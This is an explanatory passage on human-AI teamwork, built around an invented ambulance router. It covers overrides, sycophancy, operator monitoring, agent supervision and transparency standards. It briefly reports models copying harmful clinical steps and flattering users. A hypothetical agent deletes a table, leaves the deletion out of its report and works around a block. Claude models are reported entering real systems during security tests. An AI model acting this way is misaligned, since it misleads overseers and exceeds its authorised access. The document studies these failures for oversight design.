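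Designers need to know whether people's extra information is worth collecting. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure it from past decisions. Applied to what a person adds to an AI, their formula is:

value of the person's information = R(AI's predictions and person's decisions) − R(AI's predictions)

R is the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in brackets. In an invented example, the router's record lists the bridge as open on 100 calls, but it is closed on ten of them. An ideal decision-maker with only the record would always use the bridge and be right 90 times. The dispatcher rejected the bridge on 12 of the calls, and it was closed on eight of those. Following the dispatcher would have been right on those eight calls and on the 86 where the dispatcher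 accepted an open bridge, or 94 in all. The dispatcher's decisions therefore held information that could add four right decisions per hundred calls.

The calculation can show that a dispatcher knows something useful before anyone has found out what it is. But it requires knowing how each call should have gone, which a control room often never learns, and it describes what an ideal user of the information could achieve. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, people's decisions improved more when the AI held more of the information they lacked, but nobody passed information back to the AI.

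### The reason for an override

An override gives the AI evidence that something was wrong with its plan. Suppose the router's plan takes the patient over the bridge to the nearest hospital. Before the override, the router gives a probability of 0.2 to a closed road, 0.3 to a full hospital and 0.5 to neither. It expects the dispatcher to override the plan nine times in ten if either problem exists, and one time in ten if neither does. Bayes' rule then gives:

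probability of a cause after the override = probability before × chance of an override given that cause ÷ overall chance of an override

| | Before | Chance of an override | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road closed** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| **Hospital full** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| **Neither** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.50, the overall chance of an override, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that the router's plan was wrong has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, but the override doesn't show which problem to fix. A full hospital is still one and a half times as likely as a closed road, because both would have led to an override equally often. If the router acts on the more likely cause, it will send the next patient to a different hospital, but still over the closed bridge. The router could identify the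 actual cause if the override came with the words "bridge closed".

The router can sometimes infer why a dispatcher rejected its route from the route the dispatcher chose instead. If the new route takes a different road to the same hospital, the dispatcher probably objected to the road. But if the dispatcher chooses the motorway and it leads to another hospital, the router cannot infer whether the dispatcher wanted to avoid the original road or the original hospital.

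The result also depends on how often the router expects the dispatcher to override sound plans. If this dispatcher overrides half of them out of habit, the 0.1 should be 0.5, and the probability that nothing was wrong rises from 0.10 to 0.36. That possibility is realistic. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 cases in which clinicians overrode a computer's warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, and judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. A system that treated every override as a correction would have learned the wrong thing from almost a third of them.

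Asking people for a reason each time they override a system can reveal little about why they did it. Hospitals have tried this for years with prescribing alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3 per cent, which records who decided but not why. They typed an explanation for fewer than one in 200, and 68 per cent of those explanations were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

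Menus can also fail, less obviously, by omitting the user's real reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert whose users most often chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". Some typed comments saying that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible, reasons the menu covered only as "other". *Why do users override alerts?* proposes using a language model to summarise such comments for the people who maintain the alerts. The summaries could help improve a later version of the system, but they would not help patients seen before then.

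Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, so clinicians gain nothing by explaining. A dispatcher who types "bridge closed" and sees the next three routes change has more reason to explain. Holder and colleagues say that one thing designers still need to work out is a channel for passing on the "why" of a disagreement. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested one such channel for graduate admissions. People gave their views of an applicant, and a language model identified where it disagreed, discussed the differences and could change its recommendation. The results suggested more accurate decisions, but the experiment was exploratory.

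*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of giving an AI a person's reasoning. It ran 61 published hospital cases through eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case description alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps, and was told to do its own analysis. When the clinician's reasoning was expert, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often.

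The gain is partly an artefact, because the expert list contained the correct diagnosis and a model could improve just by copying it. The loss ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to none for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The clinicians' reasoning was also prepared in advance, so the average gain and loss do not show whether clinicians in practice would help the models more often than they would mislead them.

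### Skill, confidence and load

The AI should weigh a person's view by how good the person is at this kind of decision and how sure they are of this one. The person can state their confidence. In Lopez and colleagues' simulations with three models, telling the model explicitly that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading reasoning, while keeping the benefit of expert reasoning. Stating confidence will not help when the person is confidently wrong, which earlier bad advice from the AI can cause.

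Skill is harder to establish. The AI can record how the dispatcher's overrides turned out, but only when it learns the outcome, and the record grows slowly. By ordinary statistical standards, a dispatcher who was right on six of ten overrides might have a long-run success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. By the time the record is long enough to narrow that range, the dispatcher may have improved or moved to a shift with different problems.

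Load changes by the minute, and an overloaded dispatcher is unlikely to report it. The control room's software already holds some indicators less ambiguous than slow responses, such as the number of open calls and the hours since the dispatcher's last break. Sensors might measure load more directly by tracking eye movements, heart rate or the electrical activity of the brain. Holder and colleagues mention such measurements as a way to make an AI aware of a person's limits.

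Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, used scalp electrodes to record brain signals from 17 people as they watched simulated drone footage and decided whether each object was a target. An AI coloured the aiming mark red for a target and blue for anything else. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other. When the fast AI gave the wrong colour, people were right only 50.2 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while a program that classified the object from their brain signals was right 70.1 per cent of the time. With the slow AI, the figures were 61.1 and 75.8 per cent. Apparently the brain signals carried information about the object that people's button presses did not reflect.

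The researchers then combined the two sources in simulated teams. Teams of eight misled by the fast AI reached 74.2 per cent accuracy from their responses alone and 81.8 per cent when the program added their brain signals. With the slow AI, the signals helped teams of four, but teams of eight reached 100 per cent without them.

Baker and colleagues simulated these teams by combining recordings of people who had worked alone, and no operator received help from the system during the task. Their more than 11.7 million simulated decisions all come from the same 17 people. The researchers attribute the difference between the two AIs to timing, though the AIs also differed in accuracy. Three of the 20 people recruited were excluded from the analysis because of poor signals or technical faults, a high failure rate for something a control room would depend on. The program detected what people had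 seen, not how tired or overloaded they were, so the experiment did not test whether a team decides better when its AI can detect fatigue.

### When the AI repeats the person's opinion

An AI that knows a person's opinion may repeat it back to them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified, so agreeing with a dispatcher who correctly reports that a bridge is closed would not count.

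A team loses independent evidence when one member merely repeats another's choice. Suppose the dispatcher and the router each choose correctly between two routes 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent, of the time. If the router just repeats the dispatcher's choice, they always agree but are right only 80 per cent of the time. Their agreement looks equally reassuring to the dispatcher in both cases.

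Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, observed that seeing a clinician's diagnoses could influence the AI's own. In the trial, 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first. Others entered their own diagnoses before the AI analysed the case, which it was supposed to do independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 per cent of the time when it had gone first.

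The AI's copying did not clearly harm the clinicians' overall results. They scored 82 per cent when they went first and 85 per cent when the AI did, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders. But on final diagnoses and next steps, clinicians did 8.9 points better when the AI went first. The order also changed what clinicians saw before committing themselves, so the copying may explain only part of that gap.

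Copying a person's plan is most dangerous when the plan itself is dangerous. Lopez and colleagues included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and had experts rate how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the steps in the most serious category, potential death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1 per cent. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent, averaged over all the models. This method also multiplies the computation required, and may discard a good suggestion that the model makes only occasionally.

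General information about a person can also make a model agree with them too much, even if it includes no opinion on the question at hand. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, then had models give personal advice with and without this history. A short profile based on the history raised excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

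Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller but broader effect. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A conversation with a different user also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly, so the models seem to respond to social context in general as well as to the particular user. Neither experiment involved a shared task like routing, but both are a reason to test how a profile such as "senior dispatcher, dislikes the east bridge" affects the router's proposals before using it.

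The remedy for copying is to separate what the person knows from what the person concludes. The router needs "police reported the bridge closed at 21:04" before it ranks the routes, but the dispatcher can withhold "I'd go by the motorway" until afterwards and then learn from any difference between the two rankings. The separation is not always complete, because an expert's conclusion may rest on knowledge that the expert cannot put into words. Withholding the conclusion until the AI has answered delays the use of that knowledge but does not lose it.

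### Watching people at work

An employer can usually see whatever the AI can see of an operator. The employer could rank dispatchers by how often they override the router, using the same record that helps the router learn, and could use data from a fatigue sensor as evidence in a dismissal. Some people dislike an AI knowing this much about them even when nothing is at stake. Jain and colleagues describe earlier research in which people tried language models trained on their own social media data, and many called the models creepy or invasive.

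People may change their behaviour when they know it is being observed, which makes the data less reliable. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, this change is useful because a person who shares the robot's reward will act so as to teach it. But a dispatcher who expects a reprimand for too many overrides may accept a doubtful route to keep the number down. The router will then count the acceptance as approval and propose more routes like it. Even in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where individual queries stayed confidential, six of the 38 students deleted some of theirs, though only 14 in all.

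Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble raises the concerns that the scientific basis for reading emotions is weak, since people express them differently across cultures, situations and even moments, and that workers are in a poor position to refuse. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats. A system that judged from a dispatcher's voice whether they were angry or bored would normally be illegal.

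Detecting fatigue falls outside the ban because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The preamble cites systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The ban's application to overload is less clear. Counting open calls uses no biometric data, but inferring distress from a trembling voice does, and would have to qualify for an exception. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the exceptions are narrow, and general monitoring of stress or burnout at work does not count as a safety purpose. Systems outside the ban must still comply with data protection law.

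The case for sensing fatigue is strongest where a lapse could kill someone and the person is unlikely to notice it coming. A tired dispatcher may not realise that they have stopped checking routes. An AI that detected the fatigue could pass calls to a colleague or display the age of a road record more prominently. But a false alarm takes work away from someone who was coping, a failure to detect fatigue gives false reassurance, and the sensor intrudes on the operator whether or not it works. The experiments so far do not show that sensing an operator's state improves a team's decisions enough to justify these drawbacks.

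A control room can get some of the benefit with much less intrusion. Without a camera or an electrode, its software can count each dispatcher's open calls and offer to pass one on when the number is high. If the control room uses a sensor, it can show the reading to the dispatcher first, keep it out of personnel files and delete it at the end of the shift. Dispatchers would then have less reason to hide their tiredness from the system.

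## How seeing the other's reasoning leads to correction

Suppose the control room's screen now shows the age of the bridge record, and the dispatcher has a button for marking the bridge closed. A crew may still end up at the closed bridge, because several things have to happen between displaying an error and correcting it.

### The steps of a correction

Seeing an AI's reasoning leads to correction only if the error shows in what the AI discloses and someone notices it in time. That person also needs a way to change the decision and the authority to do so. The change then has to reach later decisions, or the same error will recur.

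Each step depends on the ones before it, so their chances multiply. Suppose that 90 per cent of the router's errors show on the screen, that the dispatcher notices half of those in time, and that the dispatcher can and may act on 80 per cent of the errors noticed. The chance of correcting an error is then:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

The dispatcher notices half of the visible errors, and the team corrects 36 of every 100 errors. If the display showed every error, the team would correct only 40. If the dispatcher instead noticed 80 per cent of the visible errors, the team would correct 58. At the starting rate of 36, if only half of the corrections reach the router's later proposals, the team prevents a repeat of 18 errors in every 100.

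The display matters much more when it is the weakest step. If it revealed only 20 per cent of the errors, the dispatcher would correct 8 in 100, and raising that share to 90 per cent would bring the total to 36. The steps can also interfere with each other, because adding information makes more errors visible but can make each one harder to spot. This may have happened to the nuclear operators who detected fewer deviations when they had extra displays.

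A log of missed errors doesn't show which step failed. When Verhagen asked five experts how to judge whether a person has meaningful control over a firefighting robot, they wanted to know why an operator had failed to step in. An overloaded operator may need a robot that sends fewer messages, while an inexperienced one may need training to recognise a sensitive situation. Verhagen therefore recommends interviewing operators after a simulation as well as counting the errors they missed.

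### Before, during or after the decision

The dispatcher can learn about the router at different times. A briefing before the shift can explain that closures arrive 15 minutes late. During a call, the screen can show that tonight's record is 20 minutes old. A review after the call is too late to help this patient, but it might reveal that the data feed stalls every evening at nine, a pattern nobody could see from a single call.

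Researchers disagree about how much information operators should have to take in while they work. The National Academies cite Endsley's view that learning systems need live displays because operators' training goes out of date. In 2021 Christopher Miller, another human-factors researcher, argued that busy military operators must instead get most of the information they need in briefings and reviews. The National Academies committee left the question open and expected the answer to vary with the type of operation and the time pressure.

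Experiments partly support each side. Nuclear operators benefited from live displays that showed a controller's activity next to the equipment it controlled, but not from separate displays about an agent that ran the whole plant. Most of the students who benefited from fuller displays in the vehicle experiments had no other tasks, so their results are weak evidence about Miller's busy operators.

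Whether information belongs on the screen or in a briefing depends partly on how quickly it changes. A briefing can't include the age of a record that the router will use three hours later, so the screen has to show it. Phone calls never reach the router, and this doesn't change from month to month, so dispatchers should learn it in a briefing rather than during an emergency. Endsley's argument is strongest for a system whose behaviour changes during a shift. Even then, a short live warning that the router has changed how it treats closures may be enough, with the full explanation given at a quieter time.

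### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see advice before thinking about a problem tend to be drawn towards that advice, an effect called anchoring. A dispatcher who first sees the east bridge route may only check whether it looks reasonable and never consider the motorway.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think for themselves. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and, in each, had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another, so participants could catch the mistake by looking at the picture.

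Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced thinking |
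|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. If the people who decided before seeing the AI's suggestion were at first about as accurate as people without AI, many of them must have abandoned a right answer when the suggestion was wrong.

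Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, and the published averages imply that forced thinking lowered accuracy on the other meals from about 72 to 67 per cent. That drop may be due to chance, but it would explain why catching more errors brought no overall gain. Forced thinking would still be worthwhile in a control room where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

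Participants rated the forced designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A manager who chose the most popular display could therefore end up with one that leads people to miss more of the system's errors.

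The benefit also varied between participants. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed demanding thinking. Those who enjoyed it chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement for 11 per cent of the meals the AI got wrong, up from 2 per cent. The others' rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

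The three forced designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay or a button. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial even did better on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI went first, although when the clinicians went first, the AI had often copied their diagnoses. A 30-second wait is a serious delay for an ambulance. A dispatcher could instead name a preferred route while the router is still calculating, as long as the router does not receive that choice until it has finished.

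### Letting operators choose how much to see

A gentler approach is to let operators open the AI's reasons when they want them, in the hope that they will study information more carefully if they asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using the vehicle task from the group's earlier work. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time. Students completed some missions with the basic display, some with the fuller one, and some with a choice between them.

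When students could choose between displays, they used the fuller one on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, even though it appeared without delay. About 16 and 24 per cent of students, respectively, never used it. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, having the choice also came with a higher workload, perhaps because choosing takes effort.

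Students in the first experiment opened the fuller display mainly for missions that looked hard. They had rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for missions where they kept the basic display. The stakes made no significant difference. Students chose the fuller display on 40 per cent of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus, and on 37 per cent of the others.

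This is a weakness if the choice is meant to help people catch errors, because the most dangerous errors may come in cases that look easy. The east bridge proposal is a short route with a good arrival time, so nothing about it would prompt a dispatcher to ask for reasons.

Tatasciore and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that students asked for too little information. The fuller display brought only small benefits in these two experiments, so giving students a choice had little room to improve results. When they pooled six of the group's experiments, they found that the fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad, but almost entirely by raising the hit rate. They also describe an earlier experiment in which participants who requested information on 68 per cent of trials decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately. Letting operators choose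 may therefore save time without helping them catch more errors.

### Stepping in

A person who notices a problem still has to act on it. In the first of Verhagen's studies of how people respond to what an agent reveals, 72 people each carried out two simulated search-and-rescue tasks with a virtual agent. One task required much more interdependence than the other. Depending on the group, the agent stayed silent, disclosed information, disclosed and explained it, or adapted its communication.

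Disclosure and explanations raised trust and understanding without measurably increasing workload, and explanations also made people rely on the agent more. In the more interdependent task, explanations gave people better situation awareness than silence did, but people did more of the work themselves when the agent did not explain. Explanations can thus leave people better informed but less active, which is a mixed result for correction.

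In a second experiment, 80 people worked with an agent that let them down partway through. Trust later returned to its original level in teams whose members worked separately, but not in teams that carried out actions jointly. In the joint teams, people's trust corresponded more closely to how trustworthy the agent was. Working jointly may give people better evidence about a partner's failures, though Verhagen presents this as a first indication, and it depends partly on correlations.

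Another experiment explicitly let people take decisions away from the agent. In a simulated burning building, 72 people supervised an agent that faced choices such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim. The agent scored each decision for moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, kept the less sensitive ones and passed the rest to the person, who could reassign any decision. Each person worked with two versions of the agent, a more autonomous one that passed them 19 per cent of decisions and a less autonomous one that passed them 71 per cent.

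For every decision, one group saw only the score. A second saw how much each feature, such as the number of victims, had contributed to the score. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw consequences took more decisions back from the agent than either other group, especially when the score was high. Verhagen interprets this as people taking on more moral responsibility. One likely reason is that the list of features explained why the agent had kept a decision, whereas the consequences showed what could happen to the people in the building.

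Even so, people did not step in often enough by the experiment's own standard. Ratings from a separate group suggested that people become uncomfortable letting an agent decide once the score reaches about 4.2. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions at or above that level, its supervisors took back only 27 per cent of them. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed a difference between the two agents, although one handed its supervisors almost four times as many decisions as the other. The type of explanation had no measurable effect on how many victims the teams rescued, so although the experiment shows that people intervened more, it does not show that they made better decisions.

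Verhagen then built a system for a real robot that searches smoky buildings. It proposes three destinations, explains them, and drives to the one the operator picks. Four people tried both this system and steering a robot by joystick. With the system, they had a median of 0.5 crashes, compared with 3 by joystick, but they explored 38 per cent of the rooms instead of 88 and found 33 per cent of the victims instead of 75. With four people, these numbers are only rough.

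All four operators found it hard to steer with the joystick, but 26 people who only watched videos of both systems preferred the joystick and thought the new system looked like more work. A firefighting expert who watched the videos valued the automatic driving but wanted the option of full manual control, because three destinations would not always be enough. Two of the four operators also found the three suggested destinations limiting. For example, explanations of those three would not help an operator who hears a victim in a fourth room.

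### Agents that work for hours

The dispatcher can check one route in a few seconds. A software agent may work for hours and take hundreds of steps, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. For example, a developer might ask an agent to speed up a clinic's booking system. The agent might assume that nobody uses an old table of appointments, delete it, and spend the afternoon making changes that depend on the deletion.

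*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) analyses this kind of supervision using a framework that Thomas Sheridan developed earlier for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the system what to do, monitors it, intervenes and learns. After intervening, the supervisor can return to teaching by rewriting the instructions, which may save the current job. What the supervisor learns can also change the plan for the next job. In the booking example, the developer might restore the table today and in future tell agents never to delete patient data.

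According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works, or review the result afterwards. How closely they watch depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

**Approving the plan.** A plan is easy to correct because nobody has built anything on it yet. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a tool that lets people edit an agent's plan before major work begins and attach reasons to their changes. The developer could cross out the deletion and add that the clinic's billing office still reads the table. *Atlas* (2026) describes related systems, including one by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that separates an agent's assumptions from its actions. That would help here because the developer could spot the mistake more easily in "nobody uses this table" than in "tidy up the database". However,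 the evidence for *AgentClick* consists of demonstrations, and people reviewing a plan cannot catch a mistake that the agent makes only later.

*Atlas* reports research in which people told human colleagues the overall purpose but gave AI ones long, script-like directions, because they did not trust the AI systems to work out what mattered. An agent that has only a script may have nothing to guide it in situations the script does not cover.

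**Reporting progress.** A report can be accurate and still leave out the decision that matters. For example, an agent that deleted a table might report only "Database cleaned, bookings now load twice as fast." *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for such omissions. A monitor has to find consequential choices the agent did not bring to the user's attention, such as departures from its instructions or assumptions it made when the requirements were incomplete. It also has to point to the evidence so that the user can check.

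Other tools make the work itself easier to follow. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface for watching and steering several long-running agents at once. Its user study favoured the interface for showing what agents were doing, but the study was small and its participants had similar backgrounds. The paper leaves experiments on live human steering to future work, so it doesn't show whether people correct agents more often when they can see more of what the agents are doing.

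An agent can ask permission before each risky step, but too many requests lead people to approve without looking, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope at the start, carry out low-risk actions freely, ask before risky ones, and never take certain actions. It also proposes testing whether developers review requests less closely as a session's requests add up, and whether previewing an action's effects improves their decisions or only their confidence. These are hypotheses from an exploratory study, although the first fits long-standing findings on complacency.

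Approvals and refusals are also hard for an agent to learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, not preference. An agent that treats it as a preference will ask less often just as its supervisor stops paying attention. Refusals are ambiguous too. If the developer blocks the command that deletes the table, the agent may try to empty the table instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, so that the agent has less to guess.

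**Making changes reversible.** *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends checkpoints that developers can return to, both for code changes and for other actions. Checkpoints give people more time to notice an error. If an agent deletes a database table, the developer can find out the next morning and still restore it from a saved copy. Restoring it may take much longer if the agent has since built other parts of the system to work without it. Some actions, such as sending a message to every patient, cannot be undone, so the person has to catch the mistake beforehand.

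The same work advises teams to check an agent's actions separately from its code. The new booking code might be flawless, and a reviewer who read only the code would approve it without learning that the agent had deleted the table while writing it.

### When a better AI makes the team worse

People correct an AI partly by learning from experience which of its answers to doubt. An update can make that knowledge wrong. In a 2019 paper, Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still lower a team's performance if it introduces errors in cases where people have learned to trust the AI.

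Suppose the old router was always right except on calls near a recent road closure, which made up 20 of every 100. The dispatcher has learned to decide those 20 calls alone, gets 14 of them right, and accepts the router's proposals for the other 80. An update then makes the router much better near closures but slightly worse elsewhere.

| Right decisions | Old router | New router |
|---|---|---|
| **Router, on 20 calls near a closure** | 5 | 18 |
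| **Router, on the other 80 calls** | 80 | 72 |
| **Router alone, on all 100** | 85 | 90 |
| **Team, if the dispatcher keeps the old habit** | 94 | 86 |

The router now gets five more answers right, but the team gets eight fewer, because the dispatcher overrules good advice near closures and accepts bad advice everywhere else. Even if the dispatcher learned to accept all the router's advice, the team would get only 90 answers right, compared with 94 before the change. The dispatcher could recognise the kind of case in which the old router made errors, but the new router's errors are scattered among calls that give no reason for doubt.

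Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system also gets right. If the new router still gets the five closure calls that the old one got right, it is right on 77 of the old router's 85 successes, a compatibility of about 91 per cent. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on the three prediction tasks they examined. They proposed a training method that gives a heavier penalty to errors the old system did not make, which lets a developer give up some accuracy for greater compatibility.

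A notice that the router now handles recent closures well, with a list of any kinds of call where it has become worse, would be more useful to the dispatcher than an announcement that it is now 90 per cent accurate. The accuracy figure would not correct the dispatcher's mental model, and might strengthen the habit of accepting proposals away from closures. A system that changes every night would need a new notice each day.

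### When the AI corrects the person

The dispatcher can be wrong too. Suppose the dispatcher rejects the east bridge and sends the crew to a second bridge, which the router's records show as closed. The router can help only if it receives the new route before the crew has gone far, checks the route against its records and is allowed to warn the dispatcher. The dispatcher still makes the decision, so the warning will correct the route only if the dispatcher believes it.

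In the quiz experiment by Gor and colleagues, players agreed on an answer before they saw the AI agents' suggestions, so the researchers could tell when the AI had changed their minds. Players gave up wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In the control room, a message such as "second bridge closed at 21:10, highway authority" would give the dispatcher something to check, unlike "route not recommended".

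Players were less likely to give up a wrong answer when one of the two agents supported it. In those cases, they failed to adopt a right answer from the AI 64.5 per cent of the time, and the strongest teams were especially prone to this. Deciding first can help people resist bad advice, but it can also lead them to defend their first answer.

With practice over the rounds, the players cut their share of wrong answers on these questions from 28 to 18 per cent. In 5.5 per cent of cases, they reached a right answer that neither they nor the agents had given at first.

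Warnings also lose their effect if most are unnecessary. If a router warned the dispatcher about every departure from its first choice, the dispatcher would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. It would do better to warn when it has information the dispatcher may lack, such as the closure of the second bridge, and not when the dispatcher merely prefers a route that takes a minute longer.

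## What people outside the team must be able to see

Suppose the dispatcher approves the east bridge route at 21:05. The crew meets a barrier and turns round, and the patient reaches hospital too late to avoid lasting harm. The patient's family, the ambulance service, a regulator and an accident investigator will have questions about that decision. They cannot find the answers on the dispatcher's screen, because it was built to help one person with one call and by then shows a later one.

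### Four audiences

The family may not know that an AI took part, so someone has to tell them. They also need the main reasons for the decision in ordinary language, with enough detail to challenge it. The dispatcher needs no such notice and can object more quickly by overriding the proposal.

The ambulance service, as the employer, needs to see patterns across calls, staff and months. No dispatcher can tell from one shift that colleagues on nights approve every proposal, or that crews began turning back more often after a software update. The service also chooses the system and decides how many calls each dispatcher handles, so it needs to know, before buying, where the router fails and how much attention it takes to supervise.

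An auditor or regulator needs evidence that does not depend on the employer's word, such as test results and error rates for different kinds of call. An audit might find that the router's arrival times are accurate on the near side of the river and too optimistic on the far side, a pattern nobody could see from a single call. Preparing material for an outsider can also expose gaps in a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. In August 2026, while assembling files to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January.

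An accident investigator needs a far more detailed record of a few minutes of one evening, with events in the right order, and may need it a year later. That includes information the dispatcher never saw, such as which version of the router was running, and information about the dispatcher, such as how many other calls were open.

### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

A designer can specify much of this in advance. In March 2022 the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers robots and software such as medical diagnosis programs and chatbots. The draft sets a separate scale for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency)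 to 5, and each level describes a property that an assessor can find present or absent.

For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?". A designer can provide any of these without the others. For investigators, levels 2 to 5 build on one another. The table gives the draft's requirements for robots, with an invented equivalent for the ambulance call.

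| Level | What the draft requires | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back | Recordings of the phone calls and the dispatcher's screen |
| **2** | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements | 21:05, bridge read as open; 21:05, dispatcher approves; 21:05, order goes to crew |
| **3** | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added | East bridge route ranked first |
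| **4** | The reasons for those decisions | The bridge counted as open because of a record from 20:45 |
| **5** | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A timeline with the police call beside the proposal |

The level needed depends on the system. In one of the draft's worked examples, a company designing robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals stops at level 3 for investigators, because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. An ambulance router would need level 4, because the fault may lie in its reason for a ranking. At level 3, an investigator would learn that the router preferred the bridge but not that it relied on an old record.

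To comply, a system only has to reach level 1 for a single audience, so a vendor could comply by supplying a user manual. Winfield and colleagues say it is misleading to claim compliance without giving details, and want assessors to report the level for each audience along with the evidence. Employers have no separate scale. The vacuum-cleaner example comes closest to addressing them, with an online guide for facilities managers as well as for the people who run the robot.

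Aviation offers a model for what investigators should be able to see. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. Airliners also carry a cockpit voice recorder, so investigators can learn both what the aircraft did and what the pilots were discussing as they flew it.

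### The human half of the record

The draft standard provides only a partial equivalent to the voice recorder. Its log includes the user's commands from level 2 upward and the robot's reasons from level 4 upward, but no level requires the user's reasons to be recorded.

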